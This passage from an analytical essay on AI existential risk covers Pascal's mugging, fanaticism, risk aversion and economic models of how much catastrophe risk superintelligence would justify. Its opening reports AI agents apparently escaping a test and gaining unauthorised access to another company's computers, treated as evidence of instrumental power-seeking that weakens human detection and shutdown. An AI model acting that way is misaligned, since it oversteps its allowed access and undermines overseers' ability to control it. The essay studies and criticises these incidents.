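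These incidents weaken the sceptical claim that AI will seek power only if its makers give it a drive to do so. Nobody designed these agents to seek access to other companies' computers. They apparently sought it because it was useful for a narrow task, as Bostrom's argument predicts. But Thorstad's distinction still matters, because agents that seek some unauthorised access would not necessarily seek enough power to disempower humanity.

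The incidents also bear on the fourth survival story, in which people detect and disable dangerous systems. A company that doesn't notice when its agents leave a test can't rely on doing this. If the chance that this story fails rose from 50% to 60% and the others stayed at 50%, P(doom) would rise from 6.25% to 7.5%.

How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If they were twice as likely, someone who started at 5% should move to about 9.5%, because the odds change from 5:95 to 10:95. Someone who started at 0.1% should move only to about 0.2%. If careless testing would produce similar incidents even in a safe world, neither person should move much.

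The incidents could even make catastrophe less likely if people learn from them. Developers can't learn from an extinction, so they have to learn from smaller failures like these. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said a bad thing.

### A range, not a number

The evidence is consistent with a probability of about 0.5% to 25% that AI causes an existential catastrophe over the next century. The lower figure is a little above the superforecasters' median because they were estimating only extinction and had underestimated AI's progress. About a quarter of AI researchers give the upper figure or a higher one. Neither figure is a firm limit. LeCun could be right that the danger is far smaller, but his view requires much more confidence about superintelligence than the record of AI forecasts justifies.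 The estimates of 50% or more in the table apply only if someone builds superintelligence or nobody slows its development, so they don't conflict with a lower overall probability.

Even this range leaves important decisions open. In the first section's invented example, the long delay was worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least about 0.6 percentage points. No delay could lower a 0.5% risk by that much, but if the risk is 25%, the delay would need to remove only about a fortieth of it.

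## Do very small probabilities of enormous losses count in full?

Under the expected-value test, a one in a billion chance of saving a billion people is worth as much as saving one person for certain. Most people accept this kind of multiplication when the probability is 10% or 1%, but at one in a quadrillion it leads to conclusions that almost nobody accepts. Some critics think the case for worrying about AI depends on multiplying by probabilities this small.

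### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number of people so large that the expected deaths outweigh five dollars.

The obvious reply is that bigger threats are less believable. Yudkowsky's worry is that the probability falls much too slowly. On one standard way of assigning probabilities, a claim becomes less likely as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer, but a short program can describe a gigantic number. He uses a notation in which 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Suppose that each extra arrow makes the threat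 a thousand times harder to believe:

| People threatened | Probability that the threat is real | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000000000000027 |
| 3↑↑3 = 7.6 trillion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0000076 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 10⁻²¹ | Practically 3↑↑↑3 |

The last number has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe, so dividing it by 10²¹ makes no noticeable difference. Yudkowsky's mugger uses an even larger number, written with four arrows.

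*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. Pascal had argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of heaven is worth more than anything on Earth. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to take Pascal's wallet, which contains 10 livres, and bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times as much, but Pascal replies that this is far less likely, since he doubts the man has 20,000 livres.

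That is a good answer as long as the mugger is offering money. But the mugger now claims to have magic powers, and gets Pascal to put a number on the chance that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days.

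Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

His mistake may have been to settle on a probability before he heard the promise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested we should be more sceptical the more people a stranger claims to control. If the probability we assign to the claim falls in proportion to the number of people, naming a bigger number no longer helps the mugger. Yudkowsky later objected that someone who followed this rule strictly would refuse to believe they could affect a vast number of people, even if the evidence was overwhelming.

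Others reply that refusing to pay might just as easily save people as kill them, so the possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because even the slightest difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would determine whether to pay. Yudkowsky had no solution in 2007. He doubted that any sensible person would pay, but he feared that an AI built to follow the arithmetic would.

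### Does worry about AI have this form?

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He reported in Vox that people there thought even a tiny reduction in AI risk mattered more than fighting poverty, because 10⁵² future lives might be at stake. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes his objection that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything".

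Matthews also doubted that anyone could estimate such small probabilities. In his example, which *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) reproduces, a donation might lower the chance of doom by 10⁻¹⁷, saving 10³⁵ expected lives, or by only 10⁻⁶⁵, saving a ten-trillionth of a life. The argument works only if we can tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

Some people did argue this way. Karnofsky (2016), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalls that most of the supporters of Yudkowsky's institute he met thought that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity". Karnofsky rejected the argument, and so does Yudkowsky, who says that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities, because some ways of reducing the risk have a reasonable chance of working.

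Whether the charge is fair depends on which probability we mean. The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe is not tiny on most estimates. The median answer in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any high-stakes case, whatever the probability.

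The chance that one person's donation or career prevents the catastrophe is far smaller. Suppose spending $1 billion on research would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and each dollar contributes equally. A $1,000 donation then has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, that is 8.2 expected lives saved. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that mosquito nets prevent one child's death for about $3,710, so $1,000 spent on nets saves about 0.27 lives.

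The 0.1 points is an invented figure, but the donation would still do as well as the nets if the true figure were 30 times lower. The calculation also partly answers Matthews's doubts about precision, because the one-in-a-billion probability comes from a judgement about the whole research programme and the donor's share of the cost. People may get that judgement wrong by a factor of a hundred, but they are unlikely to get it wrong by the factor of 10⁴⁸ in his example. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* similarly argues that his reasons for being unsure whether research would help don't justify a probability anywhere near 10⁻⁵⁰.

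A commenter on that response raised the more serious problem that safety research might speed up dangerous AI. If a donation has a one in a billion chance of preventing catastrophe and the same chance of causing it, the donation achieves nothing on average. A donor therefore has to judge which effect is more likely, and this is hard when both probabilities are so small.

### Votes and seat belts

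People often act on small chances of making a difference. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. Some people think volunteering is a waste of time, but Wiblin has never heard anyone reject it merely because it offers a small chance of a large payoff.

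Campaigning makes sense partly because the volunteers' small chances add up. If a million people each give $1,000 to AI research, and each gift lowers the risk by one in a billion, together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Paying Bostrom's mugger is different because everyone's chance of getting anything back depends on the same fact, whether he has magic powers. If a million people handed him their wallets, the chance that any of them got anything back would still be one in 10 quadrillion.

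This reply has limits. Wiblin could base his estimate on vote totals and the number of active campaigners in real elections, but there is no record of how often research has prevented an AI catastrophe. Campaigning also takes only some of a volunteer's time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes the same point about seat belts and cycle helmets, which Greaves and MacAskill had used to defend acting on small probabilities. Wearing a seat belt to avoid a one in a million chance of death on a journey is sensible, but it doesn't follow that any sacrifice is justified at those odds if the benefit is large enough.

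The comparison with voting also doesn't help with much smaller probabilities. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger with no magic powers, who asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint. The mugger points out that an everyday action has a minute chance of affecting the whole future of humanity. Suppose that buying the pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing extinction. With the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom thought the Earth could support, the pint saves ten expected lives. No campaign to buy pints for strangers has a serious chance of saving the world, so anyone who wants to refuse the mugger needs another reason.

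### The devil's deals

It is surprisingly hard to find a rule for when to refuse a small chance of an enormous payoff. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems an excellent deal, so the person accepts. The devil then offers ten times as many years again for another small drop in the probability.

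| Deals accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each deal multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years accepts them all and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

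- It is reckless, so that any guaranteed good, however large, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of something big enough.
- It is timid, so that at some point a very slight drop in the probability is too high a price for any increase in the prize, however great.
- It is non-transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about the non-transitive option. The best-known objection to it is that a person who prefers each new ticket to the last, but the original ticket to the final one, would pay a small fee for every swap and end up with the original ticket and less money.

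The paradox also applies to losses. Suppose someone faces a 50% chance of a million years of misery, and can swap it for a 50.1% chance of one year of misery. Refusing seems absurd, but a person who is timid about losses must refuse some deal of this kind. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for losses than for gains, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less after many others.

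### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. Funding the research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing and the person the donor could have saved will die of malaria.

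Wilkinson finds this as counterintuitive as most people do, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as when it had a 1 in a million chance. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences. Among them are that a person must turn down a deal like the devil's, and that the right choice today can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

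Suppose each extra good life adds less value as the total approaches a ceiling. If enough people have already lived well, saving a billion more adds almost nothing. A donor choosing between charities would therefore need to know how many ancient Egyptians had good lives, although nothing the donor does can affect them. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection using distant galaxies instead of ancient Egypt. Wilkinson adds that some people who reject fanaticism must choose the safe option now, even though they know they would prefer the risky one whatever historians discovered about the past.

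These arguments have not settled the dispute. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell finds that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions support it. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian argument against Russell.

Fanaticism also has strange consequences. Take a lottery that pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore swap their winnings for a new ticket, however much they had won. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar lottery for every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected value.

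They also show, under a few modest assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. This makes fanaticism a poor basis for concern about AI. A fanatic would abandon work on AI for a project with a one in a trillion chance of an infinite payoff, such as Pascal's religion or the positronium computer.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest response is to ignore very unlikely outcomes. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who maximise expected utility can end up needlessly poor and close to death, so we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the same idea in 1714, and later in the century the French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

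Wherever we set the threshold for ignoring small probabilities, we have to decide what counts as one outcome. An AI catastrophe with a 1% chance could happen in a million ways, each with a probability of about one in 100 million. Someone who applied a threshold of one in a million to each way separately would ignore the whole 1%.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called tail discounting. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, we ignore the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01% of possibilities. The 1% catastrophe then counts, however finely we divide it into separate outcomes.

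But tail discounting makes tiny differences in probability matter enormously near the threshold. On this view, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either leads back to fanatical choices or makes a person's preferences circular, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

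These problems matter less for AI than for Pascal's mugging. If extinction has a 10% probability, it is well above any reasonable threshold for ignoring a risk, and under tail discounting a cut from 10% to 9.9999999% counts in full. A donation that achieves this cut would be ignored only if we applied the threshold to the chance that the donation itself makes the difference. If a million people could each make such a cut but reasoned this way, none would donate, and the risk would stay 0.1 percentage points higher than it needed to be.

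### Bounded utility

The other main way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. A mugger can then keep raising his promise, but its value soon stops rising. This works even if we count every probability in full.

Limiting how much an outcome can be worth doesn't get rid of every mugger. At $10 million a life, saving everyone alive today is worth $82 quadrillion. If the limit is at least that high, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of saving them is still worth $8.20. But once the threat reaches the limit, the mugger can't get more by threatening more people.

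The cost is that differences between very large outcomes almost disappear. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10 billion extra years of happy life come extremely close to the limit, and compare two bets on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If utility is bounded, adding one second of misery to an outcome can make it worse overall, even if its happy years are also multiplied by 10⁷⁰. This odd result involves no tiny probabilities, so it isn't limited to extreme gambles.

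Bounded utility can also lead people to bet on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was wonderful too. A policy that would help everyone alive adds almost no value, because the world is already close to the limit. A better policy may be one that helps only a few people, and only if a wild conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible, because there would then still be a lot of value to gain.

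Bounded utility hardly affects the argument based on people alive today, unless the limit is so low that 8.2 billion deaths are not much worse than 1 billion. It affects arguments based on the far future much more. If a future of 10¹⁶ lives is worth at most 1,000 times as much as everyone alive today, it counts as 8.2 trillion lives, and its weight falls by a factor of about 1,200.

### How risk aversion changes the weights

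Many people would give up some expected value to avoid a bad outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a well-known rule for doing this. We start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. In a simple version, the weight is the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0, and that holding back guarantees a future worth 85. The expected value of building it is 90, so an ordinary calculation favours building. With the squared weights it is worth

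0 + 0.9² × 100 = 81,

so holding back is better. The weight on extinction has risen from 10% to 19%. For smaller risks this rule roughly doubles the weight, so a 1% risk counts as 1.99%, and a one in a quadrillion risk counts as two in a quadrillion. Risk aversion of this kind strengthens the case for caution without giving much help to muggers.

The rule's effect depends on what a cautious donor wants to avoid. A donor who wants to avoid wasting money may apply it to the difference the donation makes. Squaring a one in a billion chance gives one in a billion billion, so the 8.2 expected lives shrink to about 0.000000008, and the mosquito nets are by far the better choice. If a donor who wants to avoid extinction applies the rule to what happens to the world, lowering a 10% risk of extinction becomes 1.8 times as valuable as it would be without the rule.

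### Pettigrew's objection

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024) that risk aversion can also count against preventing extinction. For a longtermist who counts all future happiness and suffering, a long future full of misery would be worse than extinction, and saving humanity makes such a future possible.

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a terrible one worth −100. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40 (70 − 30), so an ordinary longtermist wants humanity to survive. With the squared weights, survival starts at −100 and has a 70% chance of being 200 better:

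−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2.

So a risk-averse longtermist should prefer extinction. Pettigrew expects many people to see this as a reason to reject the longtermist argument rather than to end humanity.

The result depends on how likely the terrible future is. If its probability is 5% instead of 30%, survival is worth 80.5, and even this risk-averse longtermist wants to prevent extinction. Someone who thinks terrible futures are fairly likely could also try to prevent them, for example by making permanent tyranny less likely. Pettigrew's argument does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction for the sake of people alive today, since most of them would lose a life they value, and for them extinction is close to the worst outcome.

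### Where the argument about AI starts to depend on this

If the chance of catastrophe is anywhere between 0.5% and 25%, it is too high for these disputes to matter. Even an estimate of 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold, which is much higher than one meant only to rule out Pascal's mugging. Whether the case for concern about AI relies on tiny probabilities therefore depends on how much a particular action would lower the risk.

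The case for large programmes doesn't depend on very small probabilities. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI is worthwhile if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is better than the campaign volunteer's odds. A reasonable point to start worrying about small probabilities is about one in 10 million, the lower end of the volunteer's odds, because there are few everyday examples to guide us below that. A $1,000 donation probably has a smaller chance than that of preventing a catastrophe. Whether it is sensible then depends on whether donors should judge each gift alone or as part of what they all achieve together.

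If we count only people alive today, spending $1,000 on AI research does more good than spending it on mosquito nets as long as the research has at least a one in 30 billion chance of preventing extinction. If we also count 10¹⁶ future lives, a one in 37 quadrillion chance is enough. Between these two probabilities, the case for the research depends on both longtermism and the claim that tiny probabilities count in full.

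Governments could face the same problem on a much larger scale. By Bostrom's arithmetic, delaying AI for a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. For people alive today, a reduction that small would save about eight lives in expectation, while delaying medical cures by a year could lead to millions of deaths.

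## How much risk would utopia be worth?

Someone who thinks AI could either cure most diseases or kill everyone has to decide how large a chance of catastrophe to accept for the cures. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the greatest risk a person would accept in exchange for the benefits. The name comes from the scholar in German legend who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge.

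A simple rule connects this number to how good utopia would be. Suppose that a future in which superintelligence goes well is k times as valuable as a future without it, and that a catastrophe is worth nothing. If x is the risk of catastrophe, building superintelligence is better on average when

(1 − x) × k > 1, or x < 1 − 1/k.

If utopia is twice as good as life without AI, the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting is 50%. If it is ten times as good, the limit is 90%, and if it is only 1% better, the limit is about 1%. Economists and philosophers who have put both outcomes into one calculation get limits from almost zero to 97%, mainly because they disagree about how much better utopia would be.

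### From 40 years of life to 1,400

Bostrom measures the benefit in years of life for people who already exist. The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would let doctors keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. At that rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises expected lifespan when

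(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be one third (1 − 40/60).

His general formula also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding quality of life. If people had 60 years left and those years were twice as good, the limit would rise from one third to two thirds (1 − 1/2 × 40/60).

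This calculation explains why Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play. A heart patient can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Everyone alive today will die, but humanity isn't dying out, because each generation replaces the last.

The 97% figure means only that, under the model's assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level. Bostrom has told critics that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, and he writes in his paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

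### Does a life 35 times as long count 35 times as much?

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled the rest of their life or killed them immediately. He therefore tries a version in which extra years count for less as life gets longer, using a value from health economics research. In that version, if we treat the lifespans as fixed, doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of success before taking the bet.

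The same person would still accept a 93% risk of death for a life of 1,400 years, because that life would be about 14 times as valuable as one of 40 years. This is hard to believe of someone who turns down the coin flip. Researchers have only been able to study how people value ordinary lifespans, and people may value a ninth century of life much less than those studies suggest. If no lifespan were worth more than three times as much as another 40 years, the person would accept at most a 67% risk.

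Impatience lowers the limit further. If each year counts for about 3% less than the year before, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years at today's value, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The limit therefore falls to 44%.

Some people would say that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and concedes that it would justify delaying advanced AI for much longer. He suspects that the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence that they would risk their remaining time for a chance to live centuries longer.

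### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence over time, people can delay the launch rather than choose between now and never, but some of them will die before it happens. With 40 years left on average, the chance of dying in any year is about 2.5%. Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk and that research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 9%, and this one-point gain is smaller than the 2.5% chance of dying during the wait. If the risk is 50%, a year of research lowers it by five points, which makes the wait worthwhile.

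In Bostrom's model, people should therefore launch as soon as the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, about 0.051 for a reduction of 5% a year. The starting risk doesn't affect this level, only how long it takes to get there. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk is at most | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
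|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | None | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense in this model only if the danger is great and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the danger too little to be worthwhile.

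In the model, launching can still be the best choice at frightening levels of risk. If the risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch comes when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die. Waiting another ten years would lower that risk to 19%, but 22% of the people alive at the start would die in the meantime. Their average chance of reaching utopia would fall from 68% to 63%. Impatience favours more caution here too. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens the best delay from 9 years to 15 for a risk that starts at 50%.

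Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system instead of guessing what one will be like. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth": the best time to pause would be after developers have the system but before they release it widely, and the pause would often last a few months or years. In some versions of the model, people should even develop the system faster to reach this stage sooner.

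This advice assumes that developers can study a superintelligence safely before they release it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test in 2026, so a system can do harm before anyone decides to release it. If most of the danger comes while researchers are studying the system, hurrying to reach that stage leaves less time to prepare for the danger.

Bostrom also considers safety tests. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing extinction fails each test 80% of the time, so repeated tests would soon expose it. The tests would be much less useful for distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He concludes that developers should let the launch date depend on the results instead of fixing it in advance. This helps only if they are willing to stop when a system fails.

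### Would great wealth justify the risk?

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, begins with wealth instead. He supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. After 40 years,

- people consume 55 times as much as today (e^(0.1 × 40) = 54.6)
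- the chance that humanity has died out is 33% (1 − e^(−0.01 × 40)).

Jones judges this gamble by comparing the benefit of one more year of AI with the risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad for them as losing about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain from growth. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because a 1% risk then fully offsets the gain from growth.

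How soon this happens depends on how much people enjoy being richer. Many economists use logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, Jones's version is

utility = 6 + ln c.

A year of life is worth ten years of consumption when c reaches 55 (ln c = 4). So with logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for the full 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. But this conclusion depends heavily on the level of risk. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss would be worth 12% of a year's consumption from the start, and people shouldn't use the AI at all.

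Jones also tries utility that levels off:

utility = 7 − 1/c.

Well-being is 6 today and can never reach 7. Consuming 55 times as much raises it to 6.98, and infinite wealth would make someone only one-sixth better off than an average American now. By the rule for k, infinite wealth would justify at most a 14% risk (1 − 6/7). If AI takes years to make people rich, they should use it for only four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

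The limit is lower still if people would get richer without AI. In a second model, Jones assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt it. If utility levels off as before, people should accept at most a 7% risk for infinite wealth, and 4.9% for growth of 10% a year.

Jones prefers a utility function that levels off as wealth grows, partly because under logarithmic utility people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. His choice is sensible, but it is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody has observed how much people enjoy being 55 times as rich as an average American.

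### Why longer life changes the answer

When Jones supposes that AI also halves ordinary mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. In Jones's model, impatience and the chance of dying together make each future year count for 2% less than the one before, so the future is worth 50 years at today's value (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving mortality lowers the 2% to 1.5% and raises the total to about 67 years. That alone would justify a 25% risk of catastrophe (1 − 50/67), before counting any gain in wealth. Bostrom and Jones therefore agree that the chance of living longer is the strongest reason to gamble on AI.

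When Jones gives future generations much more weight, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI brings infinite wealth but no medical progress, because more is at stake. More surprisingly, the limit rises to 91% if AI also halves mortality. Longer lives permanently increase the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who cares about all of them will take large risks to achieve that.

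But this assumes that people can get longer lives only by gambling on AI now. If doctors would have doubled life expectancy a century later anyway, future generations would get nearly all of the benefit without the risk. Jones notes that his models leave out safety research and the option of waiting for it.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They imagine a benevolent planner who can keep ordinary growth of 1.75% a year or let AI run the economy. AI would raise growth to perhaps 30% a year, but it might kill everyone at once. With a discount rate of 3%, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 45% risk. With utility that levels off, the planner would accept only 0.28%, or about 0.001% if it levels off faster. (Their text gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but their table and equations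 give 0.28%.)

They also ask how soon extinction could come if it were certain. With the utility function that gives the 0.28% limit, the planner would let AI take over as long as humanity survived for another 196 years. This result mostly reflects discounting. At 3% a year, a year of human life two centuries from now counts for about a 400th as much as a year today.

The very low limits depend on an assumption about the subsistence minimum, the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. The equations reproduce Growiec and Prettner's results if people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be $1 a year. Such a person already has more than 99% of the well-being that money could bring, so AI could make them only slightly better off. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the limit of 0.28% would rise to about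 9%.

The paper's planner also gains nothing from longer lives, which matter most in Jones's model. The claim that almost no risk is acceptable is therefore weak. The paper makes a stronger case for spending more on safety, because a planner who would accept a 45% risk to get utopia would still pay a great deal to reduce that risk.

### What happens when future people count

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and this omission matters more than any other assumption in his paper. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studies the timing of superintelligence for humanity as a whole. As Bostrom describes the result, people should launch when another year of safety research would improve the chance of surviving AI by no more than the yearly risk from everything else.

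Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk, that research cuts the remaining risk by 5% each year, and that other dangers pose a 0.07% annual risk to humanity, close to Ord's estimate. In the first year, research lowers the AI risk by half a percentage point, far more than the 0.07 points of other risk that waiting adds. Waiting remains worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1.4%, which takes nearly 40 years. In Bostrom's model, with the same risk and rate of research, the best choice is to launch today.

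Both answers follow from their assumptions. On Bostrom's figures, more than 60% of the people alive today would die during a 40-year wait. That is a terrible loss if only people alive today count, but a small one compared with humanity's whole future. Binder was still surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher risk.

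Haggstrom objects that Bostrom can't escape responsibility by calling his results the implications of one moral view. He argues that readers may treat them as advice, and that superintelligence may arrive before Bostrom writes the promised analysis that takes future generations into account. Bostrom answers that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that his earlier papers did the same for the opposite view. That is a fair defence of the research, but a politician who quoted the surgery comparison without its assumptions would still be misusing it.

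People alive today may also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom thinks the effects of love between relatives roughly cancel out, because grandparents want the young to be safe while the young want their grandparents to live long enough to be cured. Haggstrom points out that this covers only people who already exist. If AI wiped out humanity, someone who wants humanity to continue after them would lose that future as well as their own life.

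### Other gaps in the lifespan model

The assumed lifespan of 1,400 years looks like the weakest part of Bostrom's calculation, but it makes little difference to the choice between now and never. If people lived another 200 years instead, the limit would still be 80%. If there were only a 50% chance that superintelligence could slow ageing at all, people would live another 720 years on average, and the limit would be 94%.

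Medical progress without superintelligence would make a bigger difference, because people would have more time to wait for it to become safer. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, and safety improved by 5% a year, then under the model it would be best to wait until the risk fell below 8% instead of 32%. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, though he thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away.

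His simple model also treats death as the worst possible result. An unrecoverable dystopia could be worse. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a year in utopia is good, the gamble would be worthwhile only when

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40,

so the limit would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom makes a point on the other side, which is that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If some people would survive and live well, a higher chance of misalignment would be tolerable.

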